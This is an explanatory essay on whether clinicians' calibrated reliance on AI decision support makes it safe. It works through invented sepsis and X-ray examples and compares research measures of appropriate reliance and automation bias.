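# Does Calibrated Reliance on AI Advice Make Clinical Decision Support Safe?

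## Clinical decision support and the argument for calibrated reliance

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a drug warning, a risk estimate, a mark on an X-ray, or a written suggestion about diagnosis or treatment. The clinician still makes the decision. Some of this software applies fixed rules, while newer systems use machine learning to derive advice from patterns in the records or images of past patients. Both kinds are sometimes wrong. A common view is that these errors are tolerable as long as clinicians rely on the advice as much as it deserves, following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers call such reliance "calibrated" or "appropriate", but they use these words to mean several different things, and the argument that decision support is safe depends on which meaning is used.

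### Kinds of decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance of January 2026, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), includes among its examples of clinical decision support alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, sets of standard orders for one condition, summaries of patient data, documentation templates and diagnostic support. A hypothetical case can illustrate the kinds that matter most for reliance. A 67-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with fever, a cough and slight confusion. The physician orders an antibiotic, and the prescribing software shows an alert because her record lists an allergy to that class of drug. A second program combines her pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results into a risk score, the probability that she has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It flags every patient whose score is above a threshold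 set by the hospital. Image-reading software marks a patch on her chest X-ray as probable pneumonia. Finally, the physician gives the notes to a language model, which returns a ranked list of diagnoses and a plan in fluent prose.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) contrasts AI tools with a laboratory analyser, which supplies a measurement for the clinician to interpret. The newer systems supply the interpretation itself, which enters the clinician's thinking directly, so how the clinician handles the advice matters as much as its quality.

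Some clinical software does more than advise. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, describe five levels: information, advice, execution that a human confirms, delegated action within bounds, and adaptive autonomous management. The sepsis program would move from advice to the third level if it prepared an antibiotic order for the physician to approve, and to the fourth if it released the order without anyone approving it for that patient. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its readings at the point of care. Calibrated reliance can protect a patient only where a clinician still decides about that patient, so the argument for it applies only to the first three levels.

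### Accuracy, prevalence and harm

Suppose the sepsis program screens 1,000 emergency patients, of whom 100 have sepsis, a prevalence of 10%. The program flags 90 of the 100 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity is 90%. It leaves 810 of the 900 patients without sepsis unflagged, so its specificity is also 90%. Its accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is (90 + 810) / 1,000, or 90%.

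A physician who knows only that the program is 90% accurate knows little about the woman with the fever. The program has flagged 180 patients, and 90 of them have sepsis, so a flag is right half the time. Of the 820 patients it did not flag, 810, or almost 99%, do not have sepsis. On a ward where only 1% of patients have sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 9 true flags and 99 false ones per 1,000 patients. Accuracy would still be 90%, but 11 of every 12 flags would be false.

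Screening programmes work at even lower prevalence. In the Swedish MASAI trial of mammography, as Sánchez reports it, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were found between screening rounds. Dividing 6.4 by the total of 7.95 gives the trial's sensitivity of 80.5%. Specificity was 98.5%, which means about 15 false positives among the roughly 992 healthy women in every thousand, or more than two for each cancer found by screening. These figures describe radiologists and software working together. Sánchez's main warning is that a model's accuracy alone does not establish the accuracy of the clinician who uses it.

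Safety is a separate property. Decision support is safe if the decisions clinicians make with it carry an acceptably low risk of harm to patients, and risk depends on how severe a harm is as well as how likely. Accuracy counts all errors equally, even though a missed case of sepsis can kill and a needless course of antibiotics usually does much less damage. The comparison below assumes, for illustration, that a missed case does twenty times the harm of a needless treatment. It covers three hypothetical programs whose advice physicians follow for the same 1,000 patients.

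| Program | Missed sepsis | Needless treatment | Accuracy | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sepsis flag (sensitivity 90%, specificity 90%) | 10 | 90 | 90% | 290 |
| A flag that never appears | 100 | 0 | 90% | 2,000 |
| A more sensitive flag (sensitivity 98%, specificity 85%) | 2 | 135 | 86.3% | 175 |

A program that does nothing is as accurate as the working one, and the least accurate of the three does the least harm. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, account for this in their measure of reliance by scoring each decision on what it gains or loses, because simply counting mistakes treats trivial and grave ones alike.

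Even when errors are weighted, accuracy does not fully establish safety. Accuracy measures whether the answer is right, but harm to patients depends on what happens afterwards. A correct flag at three in the morning does not help the patient if treatment only starts at nine. Deciding whether a system is "acceptably" safe also requires a judgement, usually a comparison with care without the software, that an accuracy figure cannot provide.

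### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The vocabulary for these problems is older than modern AI and comes largely from research on automation in aviation and industry. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people interact with automation. "Use" means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or decide badly. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that could have helped. "Abuse" means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Parasuraman and Riley attributed disuse mainly to false alarms, which they said often arose because designers had ignored how rare the condition was. The ward where eleven in twelve flags are false is an example, and its nurses and physicians will probably learn to dismiss the flags, including the one in twelve that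 is true.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review on which much later work builds, gives examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See explain such behaviour partly through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to the act of relying on it. Circumstances also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

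Physicians' trust in a tool does not always match their reliance on it. A physician may think highly of a sepsis score and still have no time to open it. Another may doubt the score but follow it anyway, because the patient may not have the hour that checking would take. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, treat trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people relied on AI advice, and argue that measuring trust does not show whether reliance is appropriate. A hospital survey in which physicians report "moderate trust" in a tool is therefore weak evidence of how they use it. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, which limits how far their results apply to medicine.

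It is hard to infer reliance from behaviour when the clinician and the software agree. If a physician already believes that a patient has sepsis and the program flags her too, the physician will treat her either way, and nobody can tell whether the flag affected the decision. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own choice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise infers reliance only when the advice differs from the person's first judgement.

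Automation bias is a form of misuse in which a person accepts a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, despite other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two types of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) explains in clinical terms. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, the program flags sepsis and the physician starts treatment without reading the normal lactate result and plain alternative explanation in the chart. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. For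 example, a patient is breathing fast and growing more confused, but no flag appears and the physician moves on to the next bed.

Omission errors don't fit well with the picture of a clinician who weighs advice and then accepts or rejects it. A system's silence hardly looks like advice, so people may never think to question it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing alerts, found errors of both types and rated most of the mistakes that people missed when there was no alert as serious. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that the effect is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. It adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending; these conditions are common on an ordinary night in a hospital.

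### Four things called calibrated

*Model calibration* is a property of the software and does not depend on the clinician. A risk score is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in five patients with a score of 20% turns out to have sepsis. If 100 of 1,000 emergency patients had sepsis, a program that gave every patient a score of 10% would be calibrated, but it would not help the physician tell which patients were at higher risk.

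*Calibrated belief* is a match between how good the clinician thinks the system is and how good it is on average. This comes closest to what Lee and See mean by the calibration of trust. In their terms, trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Such belief can be measured. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), had students work in a flight simulation, most of them with an alarm that caught a fixed share of malfunctions, and then asked them how reliable the alarm had been. Students whose alarm caught 75% estimated 72% on average, and those whose alarm caught almost 94% estimated 87%. People can therefore judge reliability fairly accurately, at least when they see the alarm's failures for themselves within half an hour. Physicians whose patients move on to other wards often don't get such feedback.

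An accurate belief about a system's average performance does not tell a physician what to do about one patient. To address this, Lee and See added two further requirements for trust. It should have resolution, distinguishing finely between levels of capability, and specificity, following differences between the system's functions and changes from one moment to the next. A physician with specific trust would trust the sepsis score less for a patient whose heart medication keeps the pulse low, because a fast pulse is one of the signs the score uses.

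A *matched rate* means that the clinician follows the system about as often as the system is right. Onnasch and colleagues read Lee and See as proposing something close to this, with reliance rising in a straight line as reliability rises. They contrast it with an all-or-none pattern, in which people either rely on the alarm or do not. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* reports evidence that people do match rates. In its experiment, 138 students worked at a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. The other 10% or so took an all-or-none approach.

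Following an AI's advice only as often as it is right can make yes-or-no decisions worse than always following it, even though matching the two rates has intuitive appeal. Suppose the AI is 90% accurate, and the clinician follows a random 90% of its advice and does the opposite in the other 10%. The clinician will follow correct advice with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and override wrong advice with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Together these give 82% correct decisions, eight percentage points fewer than if the clinician had followed the AI every time.

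Among the 1,000 emergency patients, losing those eight points of accuracy raises missed cases of sepsis from 10 to 18 and needless treatments from 90 to 162. With the weights in the table, harm rises from 290 units to 522. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general rule and give the example of an AI that is 70% accurate. A clinician who follows 70% of its advice without being able to tell good from bad is right 58% of the time. When an AI has accuracy *p* and the clinician follows a random share *p* of its advice, the clinician's accuracy is (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*) lower than the AI's. This loss is above zero for every imperfect system that does better than a coin toss, and it is largest, at 12.5 points, when the system is 75% accurate.

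The calculation assumes that clinicians override advice at random, but real clinicians have their own knowledge of the patient. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, a clinician who follows 90% of the advice of a 90% accurate AI can end up anywhere from 80% to 100% correct, depending on which 10% they override. Overriding wrong advice adds a correct decision and overriding right advice removes one, so the clinician improves on the AI only if more than half of the overrides correct real errors. Since only one piece of advice in ten is wrong, random overrides would correct an error one time in ten, and the clinician has to be more than five times as good as chance at picking out the errors. That is a demanding standard, and the required improvement over chance grows as the system becomes more accurate.

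Reliance can mean how closely a person watches, and in that sense it is reasonable to match it to the aid's reliability. The students in Onnasch and colleagues' study could check the gauges themselves, so it made sense to look more often when the alarm was less reliable. Likewise, a clinician who responds to a mediocre sepsis score by re-examining more patients gains information. Matching does harm when the clinician changes how often they accept the score without doing more checking.

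*Appropriate reliance* means that, in each case, the clinician follows the advice when it is correct and keeps to their own judgement when it is not. Over-reliance is accepting advice that the clinician should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that they should have followed. The usual measures are how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis distinguish appropriate reliance from mere agreement with a machine by this ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The common view of safety depends on this sense of reliance, because a clinician could satisfy the other descriptions, with a calibrated model, a correct belief about its accuracy and a matching rate of agreement, and still override the advice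 for the wrong patients.

Guo and colleagues still object to the definition because it judges the clinician by how the case turned out. It therefore confuses forming a correct belief about how often the AI is right with deciding well on the information available in a given case. Suppose every sign at midnight points to sepsis, the program flags it, and the physician treats it, but a culture two days later shows that there was none. By the usual definition the physician over-relied, although no one could have made a better decision at the time. Guo and colleagues propose comparing the physician's choice with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. The two standards differ by the share of errors that nobody could have caught from the available evidence, and those errors harm patients as much as any others.

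### The argument

The view that users should calibrate their reliance on AI is common. For clinical AI, Browne, Bakker and colleagues write in *Trust in Clinical AI* (2022) that overtrust leads to misuse and undertrust to disuse, and that the designer's goal is to keep the user's trust calibrated to what the system can do. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* holds that reliance is beneficial only if it is calibrated to the AI's capabilities. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that researchers and policymakers often recommend a human in the loop as a last line of defence against AI failures, which assumes that the human can recognise a failure.

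American law includes a version of this idea. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that since 2016 the legal definition of a medical device has excluded certain decision support software. One of the criteria, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software should enable professionals to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about an individual patient. This criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, and its wording does not require evidence that professionals who review the basis of a recommendation find the errors in it.

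The argument for calibrated reliance is also attractive when clinicians seem to waste good advice. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez found, physicians with access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model that newer ones have long surpassed, scored 76%, against 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%. On its face, this suggests that physicians with access could have scored 16 points higher if they had known when to follow its advice.

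Spelled out, the reasoning from calibrated reliance to safety has four premises.

1. What the clinician is shown is enough to tell which advice to follow.
2. Clinicians use it that way.
3. Decisions so made are safe for patients.
4. This stays true in use.

Premise 1 is about whether the physician has the information to tell when a score is wrong. A physician who can see which measurements went into the sepsis score, and who knows that the woman's heart medication holds her pulse down, has a reason to discount a low score. In another patient, the score may be just as wrong with no sign of it on the screen or at the bedside, and then even a skilled and attentive physician could not detect the error. Premise 2 is about whether the physician acts on the available information. The medication may be in the record, but a physician with twelve patients and two hours left in the shift may not look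 for it, or may find it and still defer to the score. Failures of the first premise call for better information, and failures of the second call for better habits or working conditions, so it matters which kind an experiment has found.

The third premise connects decisions to what happens to patients. It can fail even if the first two hold. The physician and the software may both miss the same illness, so there is no disagreement to resolve. Or the physician may rightly accept a correct flag, and the patient may react badly to the drug prescribed as a result. The fourth premise is that the other three continue to hold. A hospital tests one version of a program with particular patients and staff, and all of these change once the program is in daily use.

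These premises could support either of two conclusions. The strong claim is that calibrated reliance is sufficient for safety, so decision support is safe where clinicians follow the right advice in each case. This claim needs all four premises. The weaker claim is that patients come to less harm with calibrated reliance than they would if clinicians used the same system with less discernment. This claim holds if some errors are detectable, clinicians detect a number of them, and doing so prevents more harm than it causes.

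The emergency department example shows how much the two claims can differ. Suppose the physicians there treat every patient the program flags, as well as 24 unflagged patients who look ill to them. Four of the 24 have sepsis. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.4% because the other 20 overrides were mistaken, but harm, on the same weights as before, falls from 290 units to 230. The physicians' judgement has made the patients safer, so the weaker claim holds, although six people with sepsis still go untreated.

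## How appropriate reliance is measured

To find out whether clinicians follow the right advice, researchers need to know what each clinician would have decided without it. In the usual protocol, which comes from psychological research on how people take advice, a clinician examines a case and records an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) chose this protocol in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, partly because it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led someone into an error or the person would have made it anyway. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded an answer both before and after the advice.

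### Eight patterns in 1,000 cases

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini write each pattern as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table below applies these patterns to an invented radiologist who looks for pneumonia on 1,000 chest X-rays with an AI's help.

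| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 111 | 700 |
| right | right | wrong | 110 | 0 |
| right | wrong | right | 101 | 60 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 100 | 40 |
| wrong | right | right | 011 | 120 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 010 | 30 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 001 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 000 | 50 |

The radiologist's first answers are right in 800 cases (80%), and the AI's answers are right in 850 (85%). The two disagree in 250 cases. The AI is right in 150 of them and the radiologist in the other 100.

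Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance only in the cases of disagreement, with two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer, among those where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the clinician kept the right answer, among those where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong. Writing N with a pattern for the number of cases in it:

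RAIR = N011 / (N011 + N010) = 120 / 150 = 80%

RSR = N101 / (N101 + N100) = 60 / 100 = 60%

The final answers are right in 700 + 120 + 60 = 880 cases, or 88%. The radiologist and the AI together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. The radiologist adopts the AI's answer in 160 of the 250 disagreements, or 64%.

The two rates have to be read together. A clinician who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never follows it has the reverse. A clinician who follows a random 64% of the conflicting advice has a RAIR of 64% and an RSR of 36%. The two rates add up to 100% for a clinician who can't tell good advice from bad. The radiologist's rates add up to 140%, and the excess reflects discernment. This discernment raises accuracy by almost five points over the 83.2% that following a random 64% would have given.

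Raising both rates to 100% would bring accuracy to 95%, because the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake in the remaining 50 cases.

Whether 100% is a fair target depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which follow a pattern that a person might learn to recognise. They point out that if all of an AI's errors were random, people should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. The invented radiologist would then always follow the AI, with a RAIR of 100%, an RSR of 0% and an accuracy of 85%. Nobody could do better in those circumstances, even though an RSR of 0% looks like a complete failure of judgement.

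### Comparing the clinician with an ideal decision-maker

Guo and colleagues build their measure around this problem, starting from a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose a second invented radiologist reads the same 1,000 X-rays and gives the same first answers. She adopts the AI's answer in 110 of the 150 cases where it is right and she is wrong, but keeps her own answer in only 20 of the 100 cases where she is right and it is wrong. Her final accuracy is 83%, compared with 80% on her own and 85% for the AI. She would have done better by always following the AI, so she seems to under-rely on it. Yet 80 of her errors came from accepting wrong advice and only 40 from rejecting right advice, so she also seems to over-rely on it, which calls for the opposite remedy. Guo and colleagues find the same conflict in published experiments.

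They solve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. The reliance level measures how often the person follows the AI, counting only cases where the two disagree. They judge the choice of cases using the ideally rational decision-maker mentioned earlier, who sees the case and both answers and picks the answer with the better expected result. This decision-maker provides three reference points.

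- The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.
- The *rational benchmark* is the score from choosing case by case with all the available information. The rate at which the ideal decision-maker follows the AI is the appropriate reliance level, and people over-rely or under-rely when their own rate is above or below it.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score open to an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

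The reliance loss is the rational benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the mis-reliant benchmark minus the person's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the rational benchmark, which is the most that combining the human and the AI could gain.

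Suppose the only visible sign that the AI is likely to be wrong is that an X-ray was taken with a portable machine at the bedside. Of the 250 disagreements, 100 concern bedside images, and the AI is right in 30 of these and the radiologist in 70. In the other 150, the AI is right in 120 and the radiologist in 30. An ideal decision-maker keeps the radiologist's answer for the bedside images and takes the AI's for the rest, which gives 700 + 70 + 120 = 890 right answers, or 89%. The baseline is 85%, so combining the AI and the radiologist can gain at most four percentage points. The appropriate reliance level is 150 out of 250, or 60%.

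| | Followed the AI in disagreements | Final accuracy | Best possible at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 64% | 88% | 88.6% | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Second radiologist | 76% | 83% | 87.4% | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |

This resolves the contradiction. The second radiologist follows the AI too often, but almost three-quarters of the six points she has lost come from following it in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI less would recover at most 1.6 of those points, and telling her to trust it more would not help her choose the right cases.

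The ideal decision-maker in this example has a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 70%. By the usual definition it over-relies in 30 cases and under-relies in another 30, although no one could have chosen better from the images. These results bear on the first two premises of the argument for calibrated reliance. The six-point gap between 89% and 95%, the score with no over- or under-reliance, comes from errors that no one could have detected from the screen. In those cases, the premise that clinicians have enough information fails. The first radiologist lost only the one point between 88% and 89% by misusing the information she had. RAIR and RSR combine these two kinds of failure, while Guo and colleagues' benchmark can separate them.

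In practice, the separation depends on how researchers estimate the benchmark. When no two cases share the same evidence, as with images or written notes, researchers cannot directly measure how often the AI is right on cases like the one at hand. Guo and colleagues give an upper and a lower estimate. For the upper one, they treat the outcomes in the data as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them, which would give a benchmark of 95% in the X-ray example. For the lower one, they group similar cases and ask what would have been best for each group. The first radiologist achieved three-quarters of the possible gain if the benchmark is 89%, but less than a third if it is 95%. Guo and colleagues used the upper estimate for their main results and report that the lower one supported the same conclusions.

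Guo and colleagues re-analysed three experiments in this way, none of them medical. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity whatever the participants did. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers to the wrong questions. Better-calibrated trust in the AI's overall accuracy would have done little for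 these participants, who needed help telling its good answers from its bad ones.

### A single score for appropriate reliance

Cabitza and colleagues pooled simulations from six diagnostic settings, with more than 300 medical professionals. Twelve radiologists classified 120 knee MRI scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for fractures on 12 spinal X-rays, and 21 clinicians read 20 heart tracings (ECGs). In the other three settings, 274 professionals from across Europe assessed endoscopy videos for lesions likely to bleed, for inflammation and for the severity of ulcerative colitis, with 30 videos for each task. The AI was correct about 80% of the time in most settings. Participants answered before and after seeing its advice and rated their confidence each time.

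From these answers Cabitza and colleagues calculate one score, Appropriate Reliance (AR):

AR = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000↓ + N111↑) / N

Here N is the total number of cases. The downward arrow means the formula counts shared errors only if the clinician became less confident after seeing the advice. The upward arrow means it counts agreement on a right answer only if the clinician became more confident. The formula uses changes in confidence because advice can influence people without changing their minds. Across the six settings, the pooled score was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.33. On the scale that Cabitza and colleagues propose, a score from 0.2 to 0.3 is "poor" and anything lower is "insufficient".

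The score depends partly on whether a clinician's confidence changes when she and the AI agree, so a score of 0.28 doesn't mean that clinicians relied on the AI badly in almost three-quarters of cases. In the invented X-ray example, if the first radiologist's confidence never changes, she scores (120 + 60) / 1,000 = 0.18, which is "insufficient". With the same diagnoses, she would score 0.93, which is "excellent", if her confidence rose in all 700 cases of agreement on the right answer and fell in all 50 shared errors. A radiologist who resolved all 250 disagreements correctly, and was right 95% of the time, would still score only 0.25 if her confidence stayed the same.

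Rearranging the formula shows why. Final accuracy is (N011 + N101 + N001 + N111) / N, so the score equals final accuracy, minus the share of cases in which clinician and AI agreed on the right answer but confidence did not rise, plus the share in which both were wrong, the final answer stayed wrong and confidence fell. Any large gap between the score and accuracy must come from correct agreements that did not raise confidence. In these cases, the clinician may have had nothing to learn from the advice. A clinician who starts at the top of the six-point confidence scale cannot become more confident, so a correct, confirmed and fully confident diagnosis scores the same as a failure.

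In the six settings, the AI contradicted the clinician's first answer in only 27% of cases. Even if clinicians had resolved every contradiction correctly, those cases could have added at most about 0.27 to the score. Anything above that would have had to come almost entirely from changes in confidence.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Calibrating Reliance*, applies the same formula to the same studies and gets very different results. This confirms how much the results depend on confidence.

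| Study | AR in Cabitza and colleagues | AR in Campagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Spinal X-ray | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| ECG | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Endoscopy | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.51 |
| All | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The ECG study has the lowest score in one paper and the highest in the other. Other figures that Campagner and colleagues publish may explain the difference. They imply that clinicians resolved a disagreement correctly in about 13% of all ECG cases, and that clinician and AI were both right or both wrong in about 77%. Adding half of the 77% to the 13% gives 0.52, the published score. The same calculation for endoscopy, 14% plus half of 75%, gives 0.51, also the published score. Campagner and colleagues therefore seem to have assumed that confidence moved in the right direction half the time, an assumption they state explicitly when they calculate what chance alone would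 produce.

Without the confidence rule, the formula would have counted every agreement on a right answer, and the endoscopy score would have been about 0.81. Most of the shortfall in these settings therefore comes from how the formula treats agreement, and only a small part comes from clinicians misjudging which advice to follow.

### Two biases, measured separately

Cabitza and colleagues' other two measures deal only with disagreements and are more informative. They measure automation bias by comparing how often clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. They measure self-anchoring bias, the tendency to stick to one's first answer, by comparing how often clinicians rejected right advice with how often they accepted it. Each measure is the logarithm of an odds ratio:

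Automation bias = log { [N100 / (N − N100)] / [N101 / (N − N101)] }

Self-anchoring bias = log { [N010 / (N − N010)] / [N011 / (N − N011)] }

A score of zero means the good and bad responses were equally common, and a negative score means the good response was more common. The first radiologist scores −0.43 for automation bias and −1.48 for self-anchoring bias, so neither measure indicates a bias. But she gave up 40 of her 100 right answers when the AI contradicted them. A negative score for automation bias shows only that clinicians gave up right answers less than half the time when the AI contradicted them.

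Cabitza and colleagues call automation bias negligible in their studies, reporting a pooled value of −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table. Converted to rates, these values mean that clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice roughly 14% to 18% of the time, an RSR of 82% to 86%. For self-anchoring bias, they report 0.56 in the text and 0.70 in the table, which means that clinicians who were wrong at first accepted right advice only about a third of the time. Despite these inconsistencies, clinicians in these simulations clearly rejected good advice much more often than bad advice misled them. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse is the larger barrier and that the usual focus on over-reliance needs correcting.

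Average accuracy still rose, by two percentage points according to the abstract and by 3.5 according to the results section. It rose even in the two settings where the AI was less accurate than the average participant. This is possible because a less accurate adviser can still be right in some cases where the clinician is wrong.

The protocol may have produced some of the resistance to advice. Participants had just written down their own answer when they saw the AI's conflicting advice, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a first answer can anchor the second. A radiologist who sees the AI's mark on the image from the start has no earlier answer to defend, and might accept advice more readily, whether it is right or wrong.

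### Influence, and three competing views

Campagner and colleagues use an influence index to measure how much AI advice changes diagnoses. The index is the agreement between the AI and the final answers, minus the agreement between the AI and the first answers, with both corrected for chance agreement. For the first radiologist, raw agreement rises from 75% to 91%. If "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" are equally common answers, chance accounts for 50%, so the corrected agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.82 and the index is 0.32. In the real studies, the index was 0.27 for spinal X-rays, 0.18 for ECGs, 0.13 for endoscopy and 0.00 for knee MRI. The final diagnoses in the knee MRI study matched the AI's 71% of the time, but there was almost no sign that the advice had changed them.

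The index measures how far advice moves people but not whether it moves them in the right direction. To measure direction, Campagner and colleagues propose "appropriate influence", which compares the AR score with the score expected by chance. It was negative in every study except the ECG one, and lowest for knee MRI, at −0.59. Their chance model assumes that confidence moves in the right direction half the time, which by itself brings the expected score to between about 0.50 and 0.56. Clinicians whose confidence seldom moves therefore score below chance however well they handle disagreements, so the negative values do not show that clinicians chose worse than they would have by flipping a coin.

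Campagner and colleagues also object that Guo and colleagues' definition counts how often an ideal decision-maker follows the AI but leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. The framework does account for rejection, because an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI in 60% of disagreements rejects its advice in the other 40%. Discrimination loss then measures whether a real person rejects the advice in the right cases.

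Such disagreements are common in this young field. Raees and Papangelis find three competing views of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments use the "traditional" view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Ten use the "appropriateness" view, which relies on RAIR and RSR. Two use the "dominance" view, which sorts all eight patterns by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

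The choice of view changes the result. In the traditional view, the first radiologist over-relies whenever she ends up agreeing with wrong advice, including the 50 cases in which she had already made the same mistake. She therefore over-relies on 90 of 150 wrong recommendations (60%) and under-relies on only 30 of 850 right ones (3.5%). In the appropriateness view, she over-relies in 40 of 100 cases (40%) and under-relies in 30 of 150 (20%). A hospital that read the traditional figures would worry only about over-reliance, but the appropriateness figures show that both are substantial problems. The terms also conflict, since a clinician's switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

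Researchers often avoid the choice by reporting a simpler measure. Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of the final decisions, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Schoeffer and colleagues explain that accuracy is a poor substitute because it can rise when people follow a good AI more often, even if they get no better at spotting its errors.

### What the measures leave out

All of these measures were designed for experiments, and clinical practice seldom provides the data they require. RAIR, RSR and the scores built on the eight patterns require a human judgement made before the AI's advice, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include one. The measures also require a known right answer. Researchers can choose old X-rays whose diagnosis is settled, but a hospital may never learn the correct diagnosis for a patient it sends home. The advice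 itself can affect whether the hospital finds out. If an AI and a radiologist both see a normal lung, nobody orders the scan that would prove them wrong, and the error is not counted. Raees and Papangelis add that the measures assume a fixed truth and a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice, assumptions that fit a language model's treatment plan badly.

RAIR and RSR also deliberately omit every case in which the clinician and the AI start with the same answer. They therefore miss the 50 shared errors, and they can miss another kind of harm. Among the less confident participants in the spinal X-ray study, changes of mind made the final diagnoses slightly worse overall, although the changes that followed the AI's advice were slightly more often for the better. Campagner and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to pattern 110, in which a clinician abandons a correct answer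 after the AI confirms it. The finding is fragile because it rests on only seven participants and 12 images, but RAIR and RSR would miss this pattern in a study of any size.

Often only a few cases are informative. An AI that is right 78% of the time makes about three errors on 12 images, so RSR in the X-ray study depends on how seven people responded to about three images. Even with the 100 relevant cases in the invented table, the RSR of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten points. Campagner and colleagues argue that their bias measures are more stable because they divide by the total number of cases. But the additional cases contain no wrong advice, so they add little information about whether clinicians resist it.

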